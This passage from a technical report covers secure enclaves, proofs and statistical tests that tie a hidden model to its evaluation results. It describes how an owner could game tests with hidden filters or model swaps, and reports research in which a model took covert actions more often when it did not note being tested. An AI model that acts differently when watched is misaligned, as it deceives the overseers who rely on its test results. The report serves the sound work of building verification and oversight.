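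The hospital and the assessor each compare the reported hashes with the expected ones, and send their secrets only if every hash matches. The hospital can automate this by keeping the adapter encrypted and storing the decryption key on a key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a key server that checks the attestation report, then encrypts the key so that only the approved enclave can decrypt it.

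The software also has to keep administrators out. If someone could log in remotely after the hospital had checked the hashes, they could change the program or copy the adapter. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend disabling remote login, the keyboard and the screen in the operating system, and using programs that can send out only what both sides have agreed to.

### What both sides still have to trust

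Each side has to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe. Each must also trust some firmware it can't inspect, because Intel and AMD don't publish the source code for the lowest layers. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to break a properly built system. That assumes the hardware works as designed, but researchers have found flaws in several generations of enclave hardware.

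The public software can also contain mistakes. A reproducible build proves that a program matches its source code, but someone still has to read the code and notice if it writes prompts to an unprotected log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend using as little outside software as possible. They also warn that an attacker who alters the tools used to build the program can insert a leak that doesn't appear in the source code.

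### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%, but they cite NVIDIA's measurements from 2023 and don't report any from the pilot. Other tests have found a wide range of overheads. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured 4–8% lower throughput on H100 cards. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

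*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on the same type of Google Cloud machine as the pilot used. Switching protection on cut the output of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and that of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model by 17%. Users also waited 22% longer for the first token from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen.

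Software settings probably explain part of this range. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, measured losses of 1–3% on newer B200 cards with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard software. The card did its arithmetic at almost full speed, but each instruction from the processor to the card took about 12 microseconds longer. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay.

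For an overnight test, none of this matters much. Even a 40% loss of speed would only stretch a three-hour test to five hours.

### When both sides bring secret code

So far, both sides have been able to read the whole test program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each send it their bank balance. The program outputs who is richer, deletes the balances and shuts down.

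A safety test is harder if the program itself contains secrets. Google's code for running Gemini reveals how the model is built, and an assessor's scoring code may reveal its methods. But an assessor that can't read Google's code can't tell whether it copies the test prompts and sends them out.

Trask and colleagues solve this by looking at the small operations that make up the code. Even a secret model consists largely of common operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which programmers take from public libraries like PyTorch. These operations reveal little about the model by themselves, so the two sides can agree on a list of permitted ones, leaving out any that could send data over the network or store it where another program could send it.

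The owner then blacks out the secret parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only permitted operations. The assessor still can't see how the model works but knows the hidden code can't send the prompts out. The assessor can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

This check prevents leaks but doesn't guarantee a fair test. An owner could use permitted operations to build a hidden filter that replaces harmful answers with refusals. The assessor would need other evidence that the code in the enclave matches the product people use.

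### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as a small test with public stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced the institute's prompts.

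The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 card. Each organisation set up its own servers to hold its files and mock versions of them. A researcher could write the test code using the mock versions, and both organisations then reviewed and approved it.

The whole test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the test, which used a tiny model, five questions and no real secrets.

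### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

The later pilot, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, protected real secrets on both sides. Two assessors separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from a frontier developer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent organisation, used prompts that no model had processed, drawn from MLCommons' reserve for AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

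AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine of the type a3-highgpu-1g, with an Intel processor and one H100 card with 80 GB of memory. PySyft, OpenMined's software, managed the files and approvals. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The assessor gathers its prompts and scoring code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
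2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or prompts. With a standard interface, they can skip this step.
5. Each side uploads its secret files and code, with blacked-out parts if necessary.
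6. Each side reviews the other's code, checks the report on the blacked-out parts, and approves the test.
7. The enclave runs the test once both have approved. It sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither assessor could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. In the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff judged them.

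The technical paper gives no safety scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale measurements. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure works, but outsiders can't tell how safely Gemini answered or whether the secret prompts gave a different result from an ordinary test.

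Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method to matter most for very sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The prompts in these tests can be dangerous, so a leak could do harm beyond invalidating a score.

### Where the pilot still relied on Google

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's own code remained because rewriting Gemini's software to use only public libraries would have taken too much engineering. The assessors could not inspect all of this code, and the list of permitted operations did not cover all of it. AVERI knew about these gaps and accepted the arrangement.

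Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have checked the process that builds it. But outsiders can't reproduce the finished files, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave. Intel and NVIDIA made the hardware, but an assessor in this position still can't rely on the cloud company being independent of the model's owner. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as an employee adding logged prompts to a training set. It protected less well against deliberate cheating by Google, though there is no sign that Google tried this.

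More engineering could close these gaps. The people involved found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. They hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser, but for now each test requires specialists.

### Medical tests with MedPerf

Medical researchers have used a related approach to test models on patient records that must stay secret. MLCommons' MedPerf platform sends a model to each hospital, tests it on the records there and returns the results, so the records never leave the hospital. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite this 2023 work and a newer project that tested encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google Cloud enclave.

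The original MedPerf method protects the records but gives each hospital a copy of the model. Running an encrypted model in an enclave can protect the model too. The Erlangen department could use this to test its letter-writing adapter on another clinic's notes without either side giving up its patients' data. However, the enclave project tested imaging models, whose output is typically a label or a tumour outline. A language model writes free text, which can repeat private details from the notes or its training data.

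### How the hospital can check prompts it can't read

A secret test may also be a bad one. The prompts might be ambiguous, badly translated or irrelevant to medicine, and the hospital would see only a poor score. Rajore and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor read a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the prompts are good, the chance that 100 random prompts all pass is below about

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

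or 0.6%. A clean sample of 100 is therefore strong evidence that at least 95% of the set is good, provided that the auditor can recognise a bad prompt.

A dishonest assessor could still show the auditor good prompts and use worse ones in the test. To prevent this, the assessor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every prompt, which hides the prompt but stops the assessor from changing it later. The auditor picks 100 commitments and asks the assessor to reveal the prompts behind them. During the test, the enclave checks that the prompts match the commitments.

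The auditor learns 100 of the 2,000 prompts, or 5%. The assessor can avoid using up official prompts by writing 2,100, committing to all of them, and leaving the 100 audited prompts out of the test.

### What the hospital would need

The hospital's test would be simpler than Google's in some ways. The hospital's base model is public and runs on open-source software, so there is no secret code to black out, and the only secret is the adapter. If the adapter covers every large matrix in the layers of the 8-billion-weight model, with r set to 32, it contains about 84 million numbers, or roughly 170 megabytes, which the hospital can encrypt and upload in minutes.

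The assessor may also be able to avoid secret code by treating its prompts, rubric and judge model as encrypted data and running them with public software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that an enclave program be a general-purpose loader with no secrets, because other people need to inspect it. The same program could then test many hospitals' adapters, and specialists would need to review it only when it changed.

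One H100 graphics card would be enough, since its 80 GB of memory can hold both the tuned model and a local judge. A small model may not need a graphics card. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights in enclaves on ordinary processors, and found that this can be cheaper or more secure than using a protected graphics card.

The hospital should rent the machine from a company independent of both sides. If the hospital hosted the enclave in its own building, the assessor would have to worry about physical attacks by hospital staff. Ideally, someone other than the cloud company should also verify the attestation.

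The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice of key server, but an attacker who took over the hospital's administrator account could change its rules and release the adapter. Running a separate key server avoids this risk but requires expertise that few hospitals have. A sensible compromise is to connect the key server only for the test and log every request for the key.

Somebody also has to check the hashes, review the code, negotiate the contract and pay for the work. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot, according to MINT Research, but a hospital can't count on a specialist working for free. For its first outside test, a hospital may do better with a trusted assessor, a strict contract and prompts that the assessor uses only once. An enclave becomes more attractive if several hospitals share the program and the cost of reviewing it.

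The hospital's lawyers should review the plan before the upload, because encrypting the adapter makes disclosure much less likely but doesn't automatically mean the hospital may use patients' information for this purpose.

The hospital also has to decide who receives the answers. In the pilot, AVERI read Gemini's answers, but the hospital's model might include a real patient's name in an answer. An enclave can't protect that name after sending the answer to the assessor. A judge inside the enclave could label the answers and release only totals. However, totals can also reveal private information, and the assessor would find it harder to spot the judge's mistakes.

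### Putting the whole application inside

The trials only partly match the hospital's situation. Rajore and colleagues ran Airavata, a tuned model, in an enclave, but the model was public and the test measured performance on a language task instead of safety. The Gemini pilot used real secrets and safety prompts, but it tested a large company's own model. None of the trial reports describes testing a complete application.

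A complete application is harder because every part that reads a prompt has to be inside the enclave. When the hospital's assistant searches for documents, the search program and a filter both receive the prompt, and the monitoring software may store a copy. If any of these parts runs on the hospital's ordinary servers, the hospital can read the assessor's prompts there.

The hospital could instead build a test copy of the application inside the enclave, with invented patients, local filters and stand-in tools. It would have to turn off outside logging and replace any service run by another company. Both sides would need to review much more software than if the enclave ran only a program that loads a model. Each update would also change the hash, so they would have to approve the new version before testing it.

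These changes could affect the result. If the hospital normally uses Microsoft's hosted filter, for example, a copy with a local filter may block different answers. The hospital could send a few hundred of its own prompts to both versions and compare the answers before the assessor uses any secret ones. A large difference would mean that the enclave test is weak evidence about the assistant that doctors use.

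## How can others check a result and tie it to the model in use?

An owner can commit to a specific model by publishing its hash, but the hash doesn't show which model is answering today. A hardware enclave can attach evidence to each answer that the tested model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without anyone trusting the hardware, but it takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer. Signed reports, contracts and statistical tests need far less computing and will be enough for many private models.

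Suppose the hospital lets a neighbouring clinic use its assistant over a network connection. The assistant passes an outside assessor's tests in March. In May the hospital retrains the adapter on new letters, and in June it compresses the weights to fit a cheaper graphics card. The clinic keeps receiving letters in the same style, so it can't tell that the March result no longer applies. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example if an engineer loads the wrong file.

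Such mismatches are common among companies that host public models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama endpoints tested deviated from the reference weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

### What a hash covers

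The hospital can publish its adapter's hash in March without revealing the adapter, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the weights. An inspector who visits in June can hash the file on the server and compare the two hashes.

The same adapter on a different base model makes a different tuned model, so the adapter's hash alone doesn't identify the tuned model. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses one hash for the base model and adapter together.

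System prompts need more care. An adapter is far too large to guess, but a system prompt may be only two lines long, and someone could hash likely wordings until one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number before hashing:

published value = hash(random number, system prompt)

It keeps the number secret and shows it to an inspector together with the prompt.

A hash of the weights can change even when the model behaves exactly as before, for example if someone saves the same weights in another file format. The hash would also stay the same if the hospital rewrote the system prompt, added documents, switched off a filter or raised the temperature, any of which could make the assistant less safe. Adding documents made most of the models that An and colleagues tested less safe.

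The hospital should therefore publish a hash of a manifest, a list of everything that shapes the model's answers. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a similar commitment for commercial models. It covers the weights, their number format, the hidden prompts, the templates that assemble each request, and the rules for sampling and stopping. A separate filter model needs its own commitment. The hospital's manifest should also list the search program and the collection of treatment guidelines. It can't usefully include patients' records because they change all day.

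Even a complete manifest doesn't show which model the server is running unless something connects the manifest to that server. The hospital could publish the March manifest and run the June model.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tie a test result to the model in use by using enclaves for both the test and later use. Their design also covers the answers users receive, whereas the 2026 Gemini pilot stopped once the assessors had their results. The design has three stages.

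Preparation is optional and helps when the full model doesn't fit in the enclave used for testing. The owner uploads the encrypted model, and software in an enclave compresses it. The enclave's hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions, which shows that the compressed model came from the full one. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record of such statements.

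In the audit, both sides upload their encrypted material, as in the Gemini pilot. The assessor's scoring code outputs a single result. It runs in a sandbox so that malicious code can't tamper with the rest of the software. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the prompts. This statement also goes into the log.

To run the model later, the owner loads it into a fresh enclave. The enclave's software compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The clinic sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer, along with a signed statement linking that answer to the prompt, the model and the test result. If a letter turns out to be dangerous, the clinic can show a regulator that the tested model wrote it.

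If the enclave publishes every result, the log could also discourage an owner from running a test ten times and quoting only the best score, because anyone could see all ten.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They ran the enclave on an ordinary processor and compared it with a graphics card running the uncompressed model and with two machines that had no enclave.

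| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics card | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics card. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times for running the benchmarks, but that compares the graphics card with the $2.61 machine, which has no enclave.

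Most of the gap comes from running a language model without a graphics card, and little of it comes from encryption. The enclave was only 10% slower than the 4-core machine without an enclave, but it needed a larger machine that cost twice as much per hour.

At these prices, 2,000 letters of 200 tokens would cost about $23, but they would take two and a half days, and a doctor would wait nearly two minutes for each letter. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a graphics card to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. Chrapek's and Wang's teams measured far smaller losses in their H100 tests, so the prototype's figures are out of date.

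The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an owner could test the compressed model and deploy the uncompressed one, using the signed preparation statement to connect them. That statement shows that one was made from the other, but it doesn't show that they behave alike, so the hospital should test the version that the clinic will use.

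Repeating a test can also change its result. The share of toxic answers ranged from 1.7% to 2.4% across the three set-ups with the compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the variation to random sampling. The signed statement records the result of a single run, so the owner still needs to report the margin of error.

The clinic has to trust the maker of the enclave hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. An owner could run the same audit on several kinds of enclave and let each reader choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could then expose the adapter or the test prompts.

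### How a proof replaces trust in the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on the fact that checking a result can take much less work than calculating it. Suppose the hospital says that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The clinic picks a column of random numbers, r, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes 69 billion. Some recent systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, so the chance of missing an error in C is at most about one in two billion.

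In this simple version, the clinic sees A, which would contain the hospital's weights. A zero-knowledge system runs similar checks on numbers the hospital has committed to but not revealed.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to support a test score:

1. The owner converts the model into a fixed series of arithmetic steps and commits to the weights with a hash.
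2. The owner runs the test prompts as usual and saves each prompt and answer.
3. For each pair, the owner produces a proof that the committed weights give that answer to that prompt.
4. The owner combines the proofs. It can publish them all with the answers, or make a further proof that reveals only the total score.
5. Later, a user can challenge an answer. The owner then has to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

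The proof for a live answer can come after the answer itself, so the doctor doesn't have to wait. The clinic can also challenge only a random sample. If the hospital uses another model for a share q of its answers, the chance of catching at least one in n random challenges is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 10% of the answers come from another model, the clinic needs to challenge 29 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If only 1% do, it needs to challenge about 300. The hospital must not know in advance which answers the clinic will challenge.

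The experiments by South and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. The slowest of their language models to prove had 250,000 weights, and the proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes). The owner also needed a 219 GB proving key. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the proof for one token from the hospital's 8-billion-weight model would take nearly three years.

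### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Proofs are now much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one pass through the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but that figure is the sum of measurements of separate operations on artificial numbers, not the time for a complete run on a real model.

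In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved all the layers of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on one graphics card. The largest model in these reports is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and several partners proved its answers with a prototype called FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

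| System | Model size | Tokens covered | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 | 131 seconds, added up from parts | By design |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds per request, in batches | Yes |

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 card, so 2,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take just over five hours. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Help Net Security puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the graphics-card time of ordinary serving. Older methods were far slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

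None of these systems is ready for the hospital. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token, and the hospital's Llama isn't one. It also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a long patient history. Sable accepts longer inputs and costs 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, or about $128 for 2,000 requests. But Solberg warns that proofs of this kind would leak private weights after about 20,000 uses. The hospital's adapter might leak sooner, because it is small and the base model is public.

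Most proof systems also need exact whole numbers, so they convert the model first. Models normally use rounded decimals, whose last digits can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. In one of Solberg's tests, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so the two would almost never write the same 200-token letter. Their general abilities may still be close, since two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of their originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests.

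FlashProve has the same difficulty. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the converted model's top-ranked token at every position. An owner who wants such proofs would have to serve the converted model and also run the safety tests on it. Neither Solberg's benchmarks nor the 192 replies show whether conversion weakens refusals.

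### What a proof leaves out

Even with a proof that the model wrote certain answers, somebody still has to judge whether they were safe. The hospital could publish the answers for others to judge, but they might contain a real patient's name. It could instead prove that a particular judge model gave the labels, but this means also proving the work of a second language model, and the judge could still be wrong.

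Liang and colleagues measure the probability a model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal after a harmful request, instead of having the model write an answer. This is much easier to prove, but an assessor learns little from it about the letters the assistant would write. They say that a proof shouldn't count as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

In their method, the owner commits to the weights before the assessor picks the prompts, so the owner can't tune the model to the test. But the owner sees the prompts afterwards, so the assessor can't safely reuse them. South and colleagues say that a proof could also hide the prompts, but readers would then need other evidence that the test was fair.

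Existing proofs also cover only a single run of the language model and not the rest of the service, so a dishonest provider could make up the results of a tool call (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). For the hospital's assistant, the proof wouldn't show whether the search program had retrieved the right patient's record.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof shows only that some committed weights produced the answers, not that the model is what its owner says it is.

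### Statistical tests

A much less demanding approach is to ask the live assistant some questions and compare its answers with the expected model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes such a test, meant to detect whether the model has been compressed, retuned, given a different prompt or replaced.

The test needs full access to a reference copy of the model, so it works for public models but not for an adapter kept secret from the tester. The hospital could use it to check a company that hosts the adapter, because the hospital has its own copy, but the clinic has no copy and couldn't use it to check the hospital.

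An assessor without the adapter can save a sample of answers on the day of the safety test and compare it with later answers. *One Token Is Enough* suggests using questions with one-word answers, which are cheap to collect. These can help identify a model because language models don't choose evenly when asked to pick at random, and each model tends towards different answers. Suppose the assessor asks the assistant for a random number from 1 to 10, 300 times in March and 300 times in June. The answer is 7 in 150 of the March replies and 110 of the June replies. If the model and settings were the same, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

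A significant difference doesn't show what changed. The hospital may have raised the temperature or edited the system prompt. Honest servers also differ slightly in how they round numbers, so a test that is too sensitive will wrongly flag honest owners. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *API-TAIL* to account for this, and it stayed within their false-alarm limit at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried.

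Partial replacement is harder to detect. If a host sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the average difference in answers is a tenth of what full replacement would produce, so a simple comparison needs about 100 times as many questions. Mei and colleagues detected a 10% replacement with only a few hundred requests by scoring how likely each answer was under a local copy of the expected model. The requests cost cents, but most outsiders again can't run the test because it requires a local copy.

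A dishonest host can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. The questions should therefore look like ordinary use. The clinic could mix them in with its doctors' own requests.

Tuning might weaken a model's refusals without changing its favourite numbers. An assessor should therefore include some harmful requests in the saved sample and compare the refusals, since the safety result was about those.

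### Spot checks on the calculation

Some newer systems check a random part of the model's calculation instead of proving all of it. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the owner commits to the model's internal values, then reveals a small selection of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the owner has to reveal some weights with each check, so the method is a poor fit for a secret adapter.

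Song's system hides the weights and works with ordinary decimal arithmetic, so the owner doesn't have to convert the model. It samples blocks of the calculation after the answer is finished. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

By default, Song sets σ to 0.5 and takes 105 samples from each of three groups. The chance of missing the fault is then 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt. A cheat who could try 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹.

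That is strong evidence that the whole model was not replaced, but weak evidence against smaller changes, because the default settings accept an answer even if almost half of its tokens break the committed sampling rule. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 691 samples per group and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also reports complete proofs only for small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

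### Signed reports and contracts

Schnabl and colleagues observe that audits currently rely on contracts or manual processes. The clinic would naturally start with the assessor's signed report. It should give the hash of the manifest, the versions of the test and judge, the date, the number of runs, and the results with their margins of error. A digital signature shows who issued the report and that nobody has altered it since.

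The signature covers only what the assessor saw in March. Song points out that a receipt signed by the provider is weak evidence, because the provider is the party under suspicion. If the hospital signed each letter as coming from the March model, the clinic would have only the hospital's claim that it did.

A contract can make the hospital's word more reliable. The hospital could agree to tell the clinic about changes before making them, log the manifest's hash whenever the server starts, and let the assessor inspect the server without notice. A contract can also cover parts of the application that are hard to prove anything about, such as who maintains the treatment guidelines. But the clinic may not discover a breach until something goes wrong.

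| Evidence | What it connects to the test | Whom or what the clinic has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report and contract | The model the hospital has promised to run | The hospital, between inspections | Legal and staff time |
| Statistical test | Answers to the questions asked | Whoever holds the reference copy or saved answers | A few hundred requests |
| Enclave | Each answer | The hardware maker and the people who reviewed the software | Specialist work |
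| Zero-knowledge proof | Each answer, or each challenged one | The mathematics and the proof software | About 70–95 times ordinary computing, for FlashProve |

A signed report, a contract and a saved set of test questions to repeat each month are probably enough for one clinic that already shares patients with the hospital. If the hospital sold the assistant to 50 clinics that had no other dealings with it, it could spread the cost of an enclave across them. Proofs make the most sense when the two sides can't agree on any hardware to trust.

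### Which changes call for a new test

A simple rule is that a test result covers one manifest. When anything in the manifest changes, the result lapses until the hospital repeats every test the change could affect. MLCommons has a similarly strict rule for advertised AILuminate results.

| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New base model or adapter, even from the same recipe | Yes | All tests, with new hand-labelled samples if the answers look different |
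| Compressed weights | Yes | All tests |
| New system prompt or sampling settings | No | All tests of the application |
| New filter or filter threshold | No | Harmful prompts, and ordinary requests to count false alarms |
| New tool or wider permissions | No | Tests of actions and access to records, plus harmful prompts |
| New kind of document | No | Harmful prompts that the new documents could help to answer |
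| More documents of a kind already tested | No | A short set, on a fixed schedule |
| New serving software or hardware | No | A comparison with saved answers, then all tests if they differ |
| Same weights in a new file format | Yes | A comparison with saved answers |

The comparisons in the last rows need a threshold, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. The hospital can set one by running its 2,000 test prompts twice on the old version and counting how many of the judge's labels change. Suppose 12 do. If 15 labels change after a software update, the update probably made little difference, but someone should still read those answers. If 60 change, the hospital should run all its tests again.

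Some events require a new test even if the manifest hasn't changed. The clinic's psychiatrists might start using an assistant that the assessor tested only on letters about cancer. Someone might publish a new way to get around the base model's refusals. Or doctors might find that the judge missed most of the dosing errors in March. In this last case, if the hospital has kept the answers, it can have a better judge or the doctors themselves relabel them without running the prompts again.

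## How much must an assessor see, and what can the results give away?

An assessor can learn most of what it needs to know about the hospital's assistant from the assistant's answers. It needs deeper access to find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, or whether patients' names stayed in the training letters. Even when the weights are hidden, answers can repeat private details, and 10,000 full answers could in principle hold as much information as a small adapter. The two sides therefore have to agree on both what the assessor may see and what it may take away.

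### Matching the access to the question

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a frontier model from information about its training and deployment, because an owner can share one without the other. The table shows what an assessor would need to answer each of the hospital's questions.

| Question | Least access likely to settle it |
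|---|---|
| Does the assistant give harmful answers to these 2,000 prompts? | Answers |
| Does it show a receptionist a note that receptionists may not open? | Answers and a record of its actions, from a test account |
| Did the model refuse, or did the system prompt or a filter stop it? | Answers, the system prompt and a way to switch off the filters |
| How likely is a harmful answer that almost never appears? | The model's probabilities for each next token |
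| Does the model behave well only because it has recognised a test? | Its written reasoning, if it has any, and its internal states |
| Does some rare phrase set off hidden bad behaviour? | The weights, and even these may not settle it |
| Did patients' names stay in the training letters? | A search of the training data |

An assessor needs far fewer tries if it can see the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose a test question has four options and the model picks the harmful one 0.2% of the time. An assessor that sees only answers would expect two harmful choices in 1,000 tries, with about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none. An assessor that sees the probabilities can read off the 0.2% after a single try. Probabilities are less useful when the model writes something longer, such as a letter, because many different wordings can do the same harm.

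Assessors also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests but rarely long enough to write new ones.

### The case for looking inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a model's answers are becoming weaker evidence because frontier models increasingly recognise tests. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the share of runs with covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks in other runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment.

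A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs that it recognized a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to get raw reasoning, internal states, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Apollo tests frontier models for deception, so it would benefit from this access, but the o3 result is good evidence that answers alone can mislead.

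The argument is weaker for a small model that writes letters without writing out any reasoning. Internal signals are more useful there for showing how close the model is to failing. One such signal is Guo and colleagues' margin between refusal words and compliance words. If two adapters both refuse all 2,000 harmful prompts, the one with much smaller margins may be more likely to fail when a user rephrases a request. The assessor can develop such measurements on the public base model before seeing the adapter.

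### What owners object to

Developers of closed models worry most about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that next-token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and that internal states and gradients (which show how the output responds to small changes) make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. An assessor that works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If testers find a way around a filter, their notes become dangerous because others could use them to get around it too.

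Hurel and colleagues, whose report had Google's support, also point to ordinary security problems, such as stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the test. Owners can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably be enough, but they reason from other industries and haven't measured how often assessors leak AI secrets.

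Some of these objections don't apply to the hospital, because anyone can look up the dimensions of its base model. The danger to patients remains, and the public base model creates a new problem. Someone who sees the tuned model's internal states can compare them with the base model's, and the difference comes from the adapter.

### Signals without weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a compromise. The model runs in an enclave, and the assessor works through a standard interface that provides analytical signals but never the raw weights. A controlled exit limits what the assessor can take out. The paper describes three ways to set this up, which divide trust differently between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface is still a design that has to be built and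 tested.

Much depends on the exit, because internal states are enormous. The hospital's model has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is

32 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 262,000 bytes per token

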